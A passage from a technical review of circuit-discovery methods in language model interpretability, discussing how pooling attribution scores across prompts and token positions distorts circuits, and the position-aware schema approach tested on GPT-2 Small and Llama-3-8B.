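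The circuits formed distinct clusters, which followed the order of the names in GPT-2 and finer differences in wording in Pythia, another small model. When Franco and colleagues gave models the task in four languages, the same components took part, but the signals between them often differed by language. A pooled circuit that lists only components would miss these differences.

The choice of unit may also help to reconcile these results with *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*. That 2026 study compared prompts that give examples of a task with prompts that give instructions. It looked at attention heads whose output, translated into words, describes the task. When the task was to name a country's capital, one head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced words related to cities for both kinds of prompt. On average, 73% of such heads were the same for both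 prompt styles, so pooling over prompt styles should work fairly well for a list of these heads. The 73% figure covers only heads that were consistently active when the model answered correctly, and it does not show whether the heads received the same signals.

### Positions with the same role

Pooling scores can cause errors even within one prompt. Many methods sum an edge's scores over all token positions before ranking the edges. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two resulting errors, which also occur when word scores are pooled. Scores with opposite signs can cancel, and an edge with a small effect at many positions can outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

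They measured both errors in GPT-2 Small on the task with Mary and John. Preventing the scores at different positions from cancelling changed 17.1% of the edges in the top 1%. Using each edge's highest score instead of its total changed 17.5%. Applying the same method to different samples of prompts changed only about 4%, so sampling noise explains little of the difference.

Keeping positions separate is easy if all prompts have the same number of tokens, but real prompts differ in length. The fifth token may be a name in one prompt and a verb in the next. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide each prompt into spans with a common role, which they call a schema. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the word "war" is the subject, and in another prompt "Black Plague" has the same role although it is longer. The score of an edge $e$ between two roles is then

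$$g_S(e)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\ \sum_{e'\in f_x(e)}g_x(e')$$

where $D$ is the set of prompts, $g_x(e')$ is the score of one edge between two actual tokens of prompt $x$, and $f_x(e)$ contains all such edges between the two roles. Scores from different roles no longer cancel. They can still cancel within a span or between prompts, because the formula adds signed scores in both places.

The circuits with roles reached the same faithfulness as circuits without positions with far fewer edges. Faithfulness here is the share of prompts on which the circuit picks the same next token as the full model. This held for all three tasks tested, on GPT-2 Small and Llama-3-8B. On prompts like the one about the war, where the model must complete a later year, the number of edges fell by several orders of magnitude. Part of the reduction comes from the fact that a circuit without positions must include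 an edge at every position or at none, so it contains many copies that do nothing.

The benefit depends on choosing good roles. Haklay and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the schemas. When Claude saw only the text, it put all four digits of the starting year in one span, and small circuits built on that schema were less faithful. When it also received a mask of the tokens that mattered most to the model under study, it separated the first two digits from the last two, as the human schema does, and the circuits were about as faithful as those based on the human schema. The answer must exceed the last two digits, so a span that also includes the century mixes two roles. Attributions could help refine the chatbot detector's dialogue acts in the same way.

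All prompts under one schema must have their spans in the same order. Haklay and colleagues therefore needed separate circuits for sentences that begin with "Mary and John" and those that begin with "John and Mary", when Mary is the answer in both. They list this as a limitation, but Franco and colleagues later traced prompts one at a time and found that GPT-2's circuits do depend on the order of the names. A schema that covered both orders would have to put the two names in one span, so the pooled circuit would no longer show which name each edge comes from.
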